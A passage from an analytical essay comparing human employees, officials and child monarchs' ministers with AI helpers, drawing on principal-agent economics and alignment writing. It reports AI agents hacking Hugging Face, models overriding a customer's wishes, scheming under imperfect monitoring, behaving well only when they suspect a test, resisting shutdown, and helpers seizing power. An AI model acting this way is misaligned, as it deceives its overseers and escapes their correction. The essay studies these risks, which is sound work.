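A student who reports 20 wins has an estimated cheat rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration in their top two of eight kinds of job cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the rest.

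A model by Hanna and Wang helps to explain why the two countries differ. In its simplest form, a person prefers government work when

k + g(P, C) > f(A).

Here, k is the government wage and f(A) is what someone of ability A could earn in the private sector. g(P, C) is what the person gains from government work beyond the wage, through a sense of public service (P) and corrupt income (C). Where officials can easily take bribes or draw a salary for days they do not work, g is large for dishonest people, so they are drawn to government jobs. Where such income is rare and the official wage is low, they do better in the private sector.

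Denmark fits the second description. Starting pay there is typically about 5,000 kroner a month lower in the public sector than in the private. Barfort and colleagues found that students who cared a lot about pay, or gave less to charity in another part of the experiment, cheated more and were less interested in public service. When the students were offered pairs of hypothetical jobs, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest students. In India, students who kept more money for themselves in a similar charity task were more likely to want government work. The less generous students in both countries seem to have preferred the sector where they expected to gain more.

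This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Controlling for the Danish students' generosity and interest in pay reduces the link between honesty and public service by only 30%, and India and Denmark differ in many other ways. Both studies also recorded which jobs students said they wanted, and some students will have ended up in different ones.

The comparison somewhat weakens the argument from loyal staff. Self-selection seems to attract honest helpers to jobs that offer little to take, but to work against the principal when a job offers a lot. A post that offered a real chance of seizing power would probably attract people who wanted power.

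The Danish results are also some evidence against the claim that people are ruthless whenever they can get away with it. A purely calculating student would have cheated in every round. Barfort and colleagues estimate that 17–23% of the students practically did so and that 14–17% hardly cheated at all, with the rest in between. This is roughly what we would expect if most people feel some discomfort about lying in private. But the average cheat rate was 42%, for trivial sums, so the discomfort can't have been very strong. Some students may have thought that cheating was the point of the game, although the instructions asked them to report their exact guess. In any case, many people with this sort of character go on to work in one of the world's cleanest administrations, which suggests that character is not the only thing keeping it clean.

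### Training in place of upbringing

An AI system does not apply for its job, so self-selection has no direct counterpart. Its developers decide which traits to encourage and which model to release. Its training is the nearest thing it has to an upbringing. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous body of human writing, and it then goes through alignment training.

Byrnes thinks that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because in the first stage they learn to imitate people, and most people have this drive. Optimists see this as a reason for hope. Pessimists reply that the resemblance is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he does not expect language models to lead to AI with the full range of human abilities.

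Byrnes expects that kind of AI to learn mainly by reinforcement, the way AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, learned to beat any human at Go. Such a system would have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately built it in. Nobody knows how to do that, and an AI system would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other people. One reader suggested that even if programmers succeeded, the system could learn to fool people into approving or could alter its own sense of what deserves approval, and Byrnes shares that concern.

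Present systems fall partly on each side of this division, because developers pretrain models on human text and then reinforce them for success at tasks. In practice, it matters how much of the human pattern remains after reinforcement.

In an essay on how human-like safe motives need to be, Carlsmith gives some reasons for optimism about alignment. Pretraining acquaints a model with ideas such as honesty and helpfulness before developers try to instil them. Evolution, by contrast, could not make people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. A model that knows what honesty is may still be dishonest, but training can build on that knowledge. Carlsmith adds that fairly simple training methods have produced good behaviour even in situations somewhat unlike those in training. He thinks pessimists should count this as evidence for alignment if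 they count bizarre episodes, such as the behaviour of Sydney, an early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence against it.

Human-like learning can also go wrong as it does in people. In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith discussed experiments in which training a model on bad computer code made it behave badly far beyond coding. He described the model as if it had asked itself what kind of person would write such code and then become that person. He was speaking loosely, but if the description is roughly right, a narrow lesson can change a model's behavior generally, much as a new recruit who learns to falsify one form may conclude that falsifying things is normal in that workplace.

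A faithful copy of a good secretary would not be an ideal AI helper either. Carlsmith points out that people resist being killed or brainwashed, but many safety plans require an AI system to accept shutdown and retraining. He is attracted to the idea of an AI system that may refuse an abhorrent order but does nothing to prevent its own correction, which is more than most employers ask of their staff. A system with a human-like character might also react badly to conditions that would be strange, and perhaps unethical, to impose on a person.

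No human has ever held unlimited power, and in an earlier essay Carlsmith questions whether human character could withstand it. People who agree about everyday matters may want very different things when nothing stands in their way. For example, someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants as little suffering as possible may give to the same charities. With complete control of the future, the first might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Similarly, one of Byrnes's readers said they might feel safe giving a good person a pill that conferred superintelligence, but not if it also conferred immortality. The reader would not trust themselves with that pill either.

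### Safe motives that are not human

Human character may be the wrong target for AI if it is not easy to copy and not safe at every level of power. Carlsmith develops this idea in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives, that people would find such a system's preferred world worthless, and that a superintelligent system could take over and create that world.

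Carlsmith finds the strangeness plausible. He cites transcripts in which an OpenAI model repeatedly lapses into phrases that make no sense while working out whether to cheat on a task. But he disagrees about what follows from this. An AI system would need perfect goals if people were building a ruler whom nobody could correct, whereas developers are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions safely. For that, he argues, an AI system's reluctance to do certain things matters more than whether it wants the same future as people do.

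This reluctance has to apply to actions, not their results. An honest person refuses to tell a lie today even if refusing will lead to five lies next month. Someone who wanted to minimise the number of lies would tell today's lie. Similarly, Carlsmith wants an AI system to follow its instructions now, even if one of them is to shut down. A system that wanted to obey as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to stay switched on.

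A reluctance of this kind can be slightly wrong and still work. Carlsmith compares it to image-recognition software, which may mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus but still sort ordinary photographs well enough to be useful. Similarly, an AI system whose idea of honesty differed a little from ours might still refuse nearly everything people needed it to refuse. In the argument from loyal staff, X in premise 2 could therefore be character without premise 3 requiring AI systems to have a human character.

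Carlsmith acknowledges difficulties with the proposal. Some customers will want AI systems that pursue goals over years, such as making a company profitable, and these systems have a reason to look for ways round their own inhibitions. Developers would need to rule out enough of those ways too. Strange motives also make it harder to predict how a system will apply a rule in a new case, and testing can miss the problem if the system behaves well only while being tested. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are both strange and smarter than people. He would rely on them, if at all, only until something better is available.

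He observed in the same essay that misbehaving AI systems had mostly pursued aims people could recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful or staying in operation. He knew of no especially worrying case of a system going rogue to pursue an alien long-term goal. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face seem to fit this pattern, but they lacked reluctance about their methods. Most secretaries who needed a document by Friday would not break into another firm's office to get it, however much they wanted to please their boss.

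## Pay, monitoring and divided duties

Employers rarely rely on character alone. They also pay people for good results, check their work and split up sensitive jobs, so that the clerk who enters an invoice cannot also approve it. Economists analyse pay and checking with the principal–agent model. In its simplest form, the helper cares only about earning money and avoiding effort, and has no scruples.

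### The price of hidden effort

Suppose a business owner hires a salesman to win a contract. His chance of winning is 0.8 if he prepares properly and 0.4 if he doesn't. Preparing takes time and trouble that he values at 10. The owner can see whether he wins but can't tell from that whether he prepared, since he could win without preparing or lose despite it. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

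A fixed wage gives him no reason to prepare, so the owner offers a bonus b for winning. He will prepare if

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b,

which means that b must be at least 25. With a bonus of 25, his expected pay is 0.8 × 25 = 20, although the work costs him only 10. The other 10 is his agency rent, which is what a helper earns above the cost of the work because the principal cannot see everything the helper knows and does. If the owner could watch him prepare, she could pay him 10 for doing so and nothing otherwise, and the rent would vanish.

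The rent also depends on the assumption that pay cannot be negative. If the owner could pay the salesman 15 for winning and charge him 10 for losing, the salesman would still be 25 better off winning than losing, but his expected pay would be only 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10. Few employees would accept such terms, and many could not afford the charge.

Imperfect checks reduce the rent without removing it. Suppose the owner catches an unprepared salesman with probability m and then withholds his bonus. The bonus she needs to offer falls to 25/(1 + m), and the rent falls to 10(1 − m)/(1 + m). If she catches half of the unprepared salesmen, the bonus is about 16.7 and the rent about 3.3. Perfect monitoring saves her 10, so if it costs more than that, she does better to pay the full bonus and not monitor.

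The rent is part of H, the value to the helper of continued service, so it raises the threshold probability, but by less when the prize is larger. Suppose a cashier with no scruples could steal 30 and would lose only the job, worth 10, if caught. The threshold is 10/30, or 33%, and doubling the value of the job raises it to 67%. For the manager of the family firm, who could gain 1,000, doubling H from 10 to 20 raises the threshold only from about 12% to 13%. Good pay can therefore discourage petty theft but do very little to prevent a seizure of power. A rent gives the helper a reason to keep the principal in place, but also a reason to avoid inspection.

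### Audits in Indonesian villages

According to the model, people will take less when somebody checks. This is hard to test because thieves do not report what they steal. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, got around this by measuring roads. He studied 608 villages in East and Central Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, typically with a grant of about $8,800. An elected team in each village bought the materials and hired the workers.

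A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose 283 villages to be told, before building began, that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a village meeting. When the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some sand blows off the lorry even when nobody steals any, so he also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

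About 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing in villages without a guaranteed audit, compared with 19.2% in villages expecting one. The statistical evidence for this difference is borderline, and the difference shrinks to about five percentage points in one version of the analysis. The evidence is stronger when Olken includes the culverts and retaining walls built alongside the roads, which makes the missing shares 29.1% and 19.9%. Villages also audited during construction did no better than those audited only afterwards, which suggests that the threat of an audit mattered more than the auditors' corrections. According to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, the audits saved enough to justify their cost.

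The village teams reported prices accurately but claimed for materials and labour that had not gone into the road. An auditor can check the price of gravel by phone, but has to dig to find out how much of it is in a road. Villages expecting an audit also gave more of the jobs to relatives of project officials, a practice the auditors did not examine. Olken suggests that officials may have replaced one kind of corruption with another, though he notes that relatives may have got the jobs because they worked harder.

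Almost a fifth of the money still went missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but it was mostly bad paperwork, such as missing receipts, that would not prove theft in court. Prosecutions were also rare. The audits had their largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of the money would be missing in those villages. Audits seem to have restrained village heads most where voters could soon act on the findings.

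Olken also tried to get villagers to do the checking. In some villages he had hundreds of invitations sent out to the meetings where the team accounted for its spending. This raised attendance by about 40% but did not measurably reduce the total amount missing. Less of the wage money disappeared, presumably because workers knew what they were owed, but the invitations had no effect on missing materials. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista later found in *Monitoring Corruption* (2020) that greater participation made a large difference in villages without an audit, but none in villages with one. They argue that people put less effort into watching officials when they know an auditor is coming. If so, a second monitor may add less protection than expected.

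### Fraud at work

Olken's measurements included losses that nobody had noticed, but most figures on dishonest employees cover only discovered cases. The largest collection comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) describes 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud lasted a year before anyone detected it.

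Losses rose steeply with rank:

| Offender | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

The obvious explanation is that senior people control more money and fewer people are able to question them. But the survey cannot show how honest each rank is, because it leaves out honest people and undetected frauds. ACFE asked each investigator to describe only the largest case they had recently worked on, and accepted only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible. The survey therefore probably misses the cleverest frauds and many of the smallest. It also covers personal enrichment, so it does not show how often employees try to take control from their employers.

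Employers learned of 43% of the frauds from a tip. Internal auditors found 15%, and managers reviewing the work found 13%. More than half of the tips came from other employees, and most of the rest came from customers and suppliers. Much of the monitoring in an ordinary workplace is therefore done by people who are not paid to do it but happen to notice something suspicious. The most common warning sign was that the fraudster was living beyond their means, which investigators reported in 39% of cases.

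Dividing duties makes it more likely that somebody will notice fraud. If one person orders goods, another confirms that they have arrived and a third pays for them, none of them can easily pay for goods that never existed. Compulsory holidays and job rotation work similarly, because whoever takes over the job may find what the usual employee was hiding. ACFE found a median loss of $65,000 in organisations with such a policy and $128,000 in those without. About 12% of the offenders had been unwilling to share their duties or had shown similar problems with control.

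Organisations that insist on holidays probably take other precautions as well, so the comparison does not prove that holidays prevent fraud. Surprise audits were associated with a similar halving of losses, and the same doubt applies. Olken's experiment is better evidence that checking itself reduces losses, although it found a smaller effect.

Dividing duties also fails if the people who share them conspire. Two or more people took part in 49% of the cases. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone, $125,000 with two offenders and $324,000 with three or more. Larger frauds may need more people, which could explain some of this difference, but conspirators can also approve each other's false invoices.

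### Civil servants and their budgets

Officials can take advantage of what they know without stealing anything. In 1971 the economist William Niskanen proposed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget, because controlling more money makes an official more important. In his theory, the legislature knows how much it values the bureau's services, but only the bureau knows what they cost. Miller and Moe call this "an effective monopoly over information about the true costs of supply".

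Suppose a council values Q miles of road at 100Q − Q², and each mile costs 60. The council does best with 20 miles, which are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, leaving it 400 better off. The roads department would rather build 40 miles, which are worth 2,400 and cost 2,400. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* explains the theory that a bureau finds the largest output whose cost is just below its value to the legislature, then exaggerates the cost of producing any less. In this example, the council approves a road programme twice the ideal size and gains almost nothing.

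This would be power-seeking, because the department controls 1,200 that the council would not have given it if the council had known the true costs. It would still be far from a seizure of power, since the council could cut the budget next year.

Niskanen (1996), in *Пересмотр* (a Russian translation of his later reassessment), recalls that the budget-maximizing theory helped inspire American states and cities, and Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain, to experiment with private provision of public services. The evidence for the theory is much weaker than this influence would suggest. Blais and Dion (1991), in *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat*, assembled a review of budget statistics, officials' votes and political attitudes, public-sector unions, and what bureaucrats did under conservative governments. This evidence bears on two separate claims, that officials want bigger budgets and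 that they can get them.

A survey by the political scientist Julie Dolan casts some doubt on the first. Senior American officials were more frugal than the public on 13 of 15 government programmes (Government Executive, 2002). For example, 47% of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10% of the officials. This does not refute Niskanen, because officials who favour thrift in general may still want more money for their own departments. *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (Dunleavy, 1985) contrasts Niskanen's officials, who always want more money, with those in an earlier theory by Anthony Downs, who want more only up to a point.

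The evidence for the second claim is also weak. In *Budget maximizing governmental agencies*, McGuire (1981) used the theory to predict how demand for public services and demand for public employees should respond to prices and wages, and found that existing research supported neither prediction. In *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, a chapter of Blais and Dion's book, Kiewiet (1991) cites a 1977 estimate that rising public demand explains only about half of the growth of the public sector. Ambitious officials could explain some of the rest, but so could many other things. Niskanen himself came to regard his original theory as clearly incomplete.

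Civil servants who know more than the politicians they serve seem to exploit that advantage less fully than the simple model predicts. Some may not want to exploit it, and legislatures also have more power than the model assumes, because they can hire their own accountants, compare one bureau with another and refuse an all-or-nothing offer. The record therefore supports LeCun's view that clever staff can remain under control, but it does not show that their temperament is the reason.

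### Paying and watching an AI helper

Pay is hard to use as an incentive for AI. The salesman's bonus works because he wants money and can keep what he earns, whereas an AI helper owns nothing, so fines would not work on it either. It also does not get tired, so it may need almost no compensation for the effort, where the salesman needed 10. A helper that wants what its principal wants needs no bonus, but if it wants something else, the principal would have to find out what that is and be willing to provide it.

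Developers reward models for success during training, which somewhat resembles paying for performance. But a bonus gives a salesman a reason to work without changing what he wants, whereas training changes what the model tends to do. Training still shares one weakness with bonuses, because developers can reward only what they can observe.

Monitoring looks more promising. A developer can keep a much fuller record of an AI agent's work than an employer can of what a secretary reads, writes and considers during the day. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning, in order to stop it before it does harm. Developers can also divide duties among agents more finely than a firm could among its staff.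 For instance, one agent could draft payments and another release them, though this helps only if the second agent checks the first independently.

A full record is useful only to someone who can understand it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, January 2026) applies the economists' model to systems in which a supervisor, either a person or a language model, assigns parts of a task to AI agents. It gives three reasons why the supervisor will know less than the agents. Each agent works from its own limited store of text, which the others do not automatically see. Nobody can reliably read an agent's reasons from the billions of numbers that make up the model. And an agent's explanation may omit or misrepresent the reasoning behind its answer.

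Checking also takes time. Rauba and colleagues note that language models could by then complete tasks that take a person about five hours, up from about half an hour a year earlier. Newer models can handle longer tasks. If checking a piece of work takes longer than doing it, a human supervisor gains little by delegating. An AI supervisor can read faster, but it can lose track of information in a very long record. Better technology might let the supervisor see everything, but Rauba and colleagues doubt that this would reveal what an agent intends. They add that if observation took no effort, there would be little reason to delegate.

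When checking the salesman's work is too expensive, the business owner can instead pay him his economic rent and judge him by results. A principal whose AI helper does not respond to pay cannot do this, and must check the work, trust the helper's training or give it less to do.

Rauba and colleagues argue that scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its principal does not share, is a rational response to imperfect monitoring. They divide it into two problems from economics. In moral hazard, the agent does something harmful that the principal cannot see. In adverse selection, the agent conceals what kind of agent it is to gain trust, like a dealer who hides a car's faults until the buyer has paid. Their conclusion holds only if the agent's aims conflict with the principal's. If the agent reports truthfully because it wants the same thing as the principal, its private information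 does no harm.

They consider the objection that even people do not behave like the calculating agents of economic theory. They reply that developers train language models to optimise an objective, so the theory may suit such models better than it suits people. But a system trained with an objective need not adopt it as a goal, or plan consistently towards any goal. They also acknowledge that it is unclear what a contract with an AI system would be. Their example of a good contract involves a human gold miner, whose effort costs 10 and raises the chance of finding gold from one-third to two-thirds. They give him a bonus of 100, although on their figures 30 would be enough if he cares only about expected pay. The example shows how a bonus can motivate someone who wants money, but they do not say what would replace money for an AI agent.

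In 2023, Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson tried the comparison with human helpers on much earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models a simple online shopping task and found that both would sometimes override the customer's wishes. The experiment showed that a model can come into conflict with the person it is helping without scheming, because the values it learns in training may differ from what that person wants. The result is weak evidence about how today's far more capable agents behave.

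### Helpers that suspect a test

Employers can learn something about a clerk from an announced audit, but they learn more from a surprise one. The same is true of AI systems, which are becoming harder to surprise because they now often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026 AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Suspicion is not a sign of bad intentions. An honest clerk may also guess that the stranger with a notebook is an auditor, and go on working as before. The trouble is that suspicion makes a contented helper and a deterred one harder to tell apart. Suppose an observer thinks the two equally likely, and that a deterred model behaves well in a test only when it suspects one, which it does nine times out of ten. One clean test then raises the probability that the model is contented from 50% to

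0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%.

If the model could never recognise a test, one clean result would be conclusive. Twenty clean tests would raise the probability to about 89% if the model's suspicion in each test were independent of its suspicion in the others. It probably isn't, because a model that recognises one test is likely to recognise similar ones, so twenty similar tests may provide little more evidence than one.

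Suspicion might also be useful. A clerk who never knows when the auditor will come has to keep honest books all year, and a deterred model that could not tell tests from real work would have a reason to behave well in both. Suspicion may make a model more careful if it expects people to correct or restrict it for misconduct. But if it concludes that nothing around it is real, it may take risks it would avoid if it thought people could get hurt. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many methods of monitoring AI are new and that researchers poorly understand how well they work.

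## Helpers more capable than the people they serve

An employer who wants to audit the books has to understand them or know someone who does. This is usually possible, because most human helpers are about as capable in general as the people they serve, even if they know far more about their own work. A minister who distrusts an economist's advice can ask another economist and follow most of the answer. The good conduct of ordinary staff is therefore weak evidence about helpers who are far more capable than their principals at almost everything. Child monarchs are the best-documented human principals with such helpers, and in 2019 they became the test case in an argument about AI.

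### Hanson's young monarch

The argument began with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggested that people could lose control of AI gradually, without a surprise attack by a malicious system. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice. It is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the society he wants, because trial and error cannot settle that. Christiano expected AI to widen this gap, with companies increasingly raising profits by manipulating customers and police forces reducing complaints by creating a false sense of security. Some systems would also seek influence, and these would tend to accumulate it. Eventually, so many automated systems might fail together that people could not recover.

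The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that these fears do not fit what economists know about helpers. He finds it plausible that agency rents, and the other losses from delegating, grow roughly in proportion to the work done. Suppose a helper produces 100 and the principal loses 10 of it. With a helper twice as productive, the principal would lose 20 of 200, so the principal's share would rise from 90 to 180. The principal would end up worse off only if the losses grew from 10 to more than 110 while output doubled.

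Hanson lists conditions that economists have found to make helpers harder to manage, and intelligence is not among them. The conditions include helpers being able to hide what they know and do, results depending heavily on luck, a helper being difficult to replace, and helpers being able to coordinate easily. He adds that the standard models assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, and still typically predict modest rents.

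The salesman with the bonus shows how this can happen. Suppose the business owner replaces him with an abler one, who wins the contract with probability 0.95 if he prepares and 0.55 if he doesn't. Preparing still costs him 10 and raises his chance by 0.4, so the bonus he needs is still 25. His expected pay is 0.95 × 25 = 23.75. After the cost of preparing, his rent is 13.75, up from 10. If the contract is worth 100 to the owner, her expected profit also rises, from 60 to 71.25, even though she pays him more.

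Hanson then imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom. He thinks it "far from obvious" that the child would be worse off, on average, with more capable ministers, and he suspects the opposite. He allows that something special about AI could make it an exception, but says that anyone who thinks so has to argue for it. He also argues that even unusually severe problems would not justify trying to solve them long before anyone knows the details of powerful AI. That advice was more reasonable in 2019 than it is now, when developers have capable agents to study.

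### What the models leave out

The salesman reasons perfectly, but he has only two options, to prepare or not. A more capable person can also think of options that would not occur to others. Suppose the abler salesman realises that he could secretly sell the owner's customer list to a rival, which would cost her 100. The bonus she offers does not prevent this, because she designed it to make him prepare. If he sells the list, her expected profit of 71.25 becomes an expected loss of 28.75.

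A commenter on a reply to Hanson made a similar criticism, suspecting that the agents in economists' models have unlimited rationality but extremely limited sets of actions. If every agent in a model is already perfectly rational, the model cannot show what happens when agents become smarter. This seems to me the weakest point in Hanson's case.

In most models, the principal also knows every action open to the agent, and a court will enforce any contract between them. Very few include a principal who reasons less well than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that profits from its customers' mistakes. In one exception, an employer does not know that a worker can improve short-term results in ways that later harm the firm. The worker does so and the employer loses, but this follows almost directly from the employer's assumed ignorance. The model is not evidence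 of how often real principals overlook something important.

Hanson has answered that simple models, such as supply and demand, can still be useful. He adds that real employers are unaware of many things, and that economists would have good reason to model this unawareness more if it caused a large share of the trouble with helpers. That is a fair point about ordinary employers, but the dispute is about whether unawareness gets worse as the gap in ability between helper and employer grows, and ordinary workplaces offer few cases of a very large gap.

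Christiano instead argues that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. AI systems would accumulate wealth and influence from these rents, and the serious harm would come later, from what they did with that wealth and influence. Similarly, an employee who saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer may have earned only a normal rent. Hanson's evidence about the size of rents does not rule out Christiano's scenario, but it does bear on how quickly AI systems could accumulate influence.

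### Deposed children

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered Hanson with examples of real monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). Edward V of England was twelve, the age of Hanson's imaginary ruler, when his "protector" took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, had reigned for 36 days when his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong also cites the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest. Guangxu had come to the throne as a small boy but was 27 by then, so he is a poor example of a helpless child.

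Armstrong argues that economists mostly study helpers where strong institutions punish the worst betrayals. In politics, where institutions have often been weaker, helpers have committed much worse betrayals. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on whether institutions or rivals can restrain AI systems. Armstrong would not count on them to do so, but he treats the question as open.

One commenter objected that a list of deposed children suffers from obvious selection bias. Armstrong had pointed out that advisers also overthrew many adult emperors and kings. If they overthrow children no more often than adults, the extra gap in ability does not seem to make betrayal more likely. Armstrong replied that he had mentioned child rulers mainly because Hanson had, and deposition because economists seldom, if ever, list it among the problems of delegation. The commenter maintained that the relevant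 evidence is the comparison with adults, but had also noted that both adult and child kings had human ministers, so even equal rates would leave open whether ministers much abler than any human would be more dangerous.

Another commenter thought Hanson had answered the wrong question, because he considered whether more capable helpers are dangerous on average, while Christiano's worry could be that at least one of them is. More capable helpers could be better for the typical principal and still raise the risk of disaster. If each of 1,000 powerful helpers independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

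### Kings who came to the throne young

The fairest test would compare how often helpers overthrew child and adult rulers in similar circumstances. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) is a partial version of that test. It covers the fates of 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It counts a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. The paper is mainly about rules of succession. Under primogeniture the eldest son inherits, under agnatic seniority the ruler's eldest brother does, and in elective monarchies the elite chooses the ruler, usually from a royal family.

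| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average age at accession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 26 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 30 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 35 |

Primogeniture is the succession rule most likely to put a child on the throne, because the heir inherits whether or not he is ready. It was still by far the safest rule for the monarch. Kokkonen and Sundell attribute this partly to the patience of a king's son, who can expect to outlive his father and reign for a long time, whereas a brother close to the king's age may have to act soon or never rule.

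Kokkonen and Sundell also estimated the effect of age, allowing for the succession rule and several other differences between states. Each extra year of age at accession was associated with about a 2% higher risk of deposition. If that held at every age, a king who succeeded at ten would run about a third less risk than one who succeeded at thirty. When they used a narrower, existing list of depositions, the effect was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither estimate is evidence that youth put a monarch in danger. They think a young king could win the elite's loyalty because he would be there to reward it for decades; in the threshold formula, this means a larger H for his helpers.

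This is weak evidence for Hanson. The calculation assumes that each year of age matters equally, and Kokkonen and Sundell do not separately compare children with adults, so a danger specific to ten-year-olds could go undetected among hundreds of adults. A boy who succeeded at ten and reigned until fifty also spent most of his reign as an adult. Many of the people who deposed kings were not really helpers, and some were brothers or cousins with their own claim to the throne.

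Another problem is that a regent might take control without deposing anyone. Kokkonen and Sundell reasonably treat regents as servants of the child in whose name they governed, so they would count a boy whose regent ignored him completely as a king who kept his throne.

### Fighting over the king

The historian Emily Joan Ward (2017) studied seven boy kings in *Child Kingship in England, Scotland, France, and Germany, c.1050*. Chronicles suggest that at least four of them faced a rival for the throne, but Ward concludes that only two faced a serious and sustained challenge, and that both challenges arose from circumstances left over from the previous reign. In England, for example, rebel barons had invited Prince Louis of France to fight King John before John died and left the crown to his nine-year-old son, Henry III. Nobles turned to violence early in almost every boy's reign, but Ward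 argues that they did so at the start of adults' reigns too, often because they were unhappy with the royal government or felt wronged over land or property.

Nobles mostly wanted control of the child. Ward's *Royal Childhood and Child Kingship* retells a story from the chronicler Lampert of Hersfeld. In 1062, Archbishop Anno of Cologne invited Henry IV of Germany, then eleven, to inspect a new ship on the Rhine, and Anno's men pushed off as soon as the boy was aboard. Henry jumped into the river, a cousin dived in after him, and the kidnappers took him 40 miles to Cologne. Anno and his allies then took over the government from the king's mother, Agnes of Poitou. According to another writer of the time, they seized the royal dignity and left the child to play with other children.

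Ward sees kidnappings like Anno's as a sign that nobles accepted child kings, since a king whose authority nobody recognised would hardly be worth kidnapping. She is right, but Anno still took away Henry's say over who governed for him, which comes close to a seizure of power even though Henry kept his crown. Counting only depositions would therefore understate how often capable helpers gained control over a young king.

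Rival helpers also watched each other. Alan Durward, a senior royal officer in Scotland, had married an illegitimate half-sister of Alexander III. In 1251 his opponents accused him of treason for asking the pope to legitimise his daughters, which might have put them in line for the throne. He lost his office but was back on the king's council four years later. Ward thinks Durward may only have been worried about what would happen if the king died. In either case, the people who noticed and objected were experienced politicians like Durward, while the king was only about ten.

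Boy kings had not always been so safe. In History Today's *Minor Monarchs*, Ward counts nearly 100 European and Byzantine rulers who succeeded before the age of fifteen between 500 and 1500. Violence against them was fairly common in the early centuries. After the Frankish king Chlodomer died in 524, his brothers murdered his two young sons to deny them a share of the kingdom. By the eleventh century such killings were rarer in many kingdoms, partly because changes in inheritance left fewer adult relatives with a competing claim. The children had presumably not become better at defending themselves, so the improvement must have come from their surroundings. This supports Armstrong's view that institutions matter more than the gap in ability.

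Some people at the time shared Hanson's opinion. The monk Ælred of Rievaulx, writing about the twelve-year-old Malcolm IV of Scotland, wrote that a boy who takes advice may rule better than an older king who relies on himself. But good advice does not seem to have fully made up for a weak ruler. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer studied European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century and found that states did better under rulers of greater cognitive ability. These rulers inherited their thrones regardless of talent, and inbreeding made some of them less able more or less by chance, which helps to show that ability caused the difference. If capable ministers could have done the ruler's thinking, the ruler's ability should have mattered little. The finding concerns dull kings more than young ones, and it does not show whether a dull king was better off with dull ministers,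 but it suggests that a principal needs some ability to benefit fully from able helpers.

In China, some regents took the throne. Wang Mang governed for a child heir of the Han dynasty before declaring himself emperor in AD 9 and founding the Xin dynasty. In 581 Yang Jian, regent for a child emperor of the Northern Zhou, founded the Sui dynasty, which later reunited the country. A European regent from outside the royal family would have found this difficult, because the nobility generally expected kings to have royal blood, but Chinese political thought allowed Heaven to transfer its mandate to a new family. Wang Mang had compared himself to the Duke of Zhou, the traditional model of a regent who hands power back, and for years an observer could not have told from his conduct whether he would do the same.

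### Choosing a helper you cannot judge

Hanson's child monarch chooses ministers from a pool, and a more capable pool helps only if the child can tell which candidates are trustworthy. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra built her own comparison around this difficulty. In it, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. Without CVs or references, the child must hire someone to run the company, invest the money and make the decisions a parent would make. Some applicants are "saints", who want what is good for the child in the long run, some are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child now, and some are "schemers", who want the company for their own purposes.

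The child could ask applicants to explain their plans, but cannot tell a good plan from one that only sounds good. If the child chose the applicant whose decisions most resembled the child's own, the company would go either to someone who would run it as an eight-year-old would or to a schemer who was pretending. The child could also let several people run the company for a trial period and see who produces the most happiness or the largest bank balance, but a sycophant or a schemer could manage either for that long.

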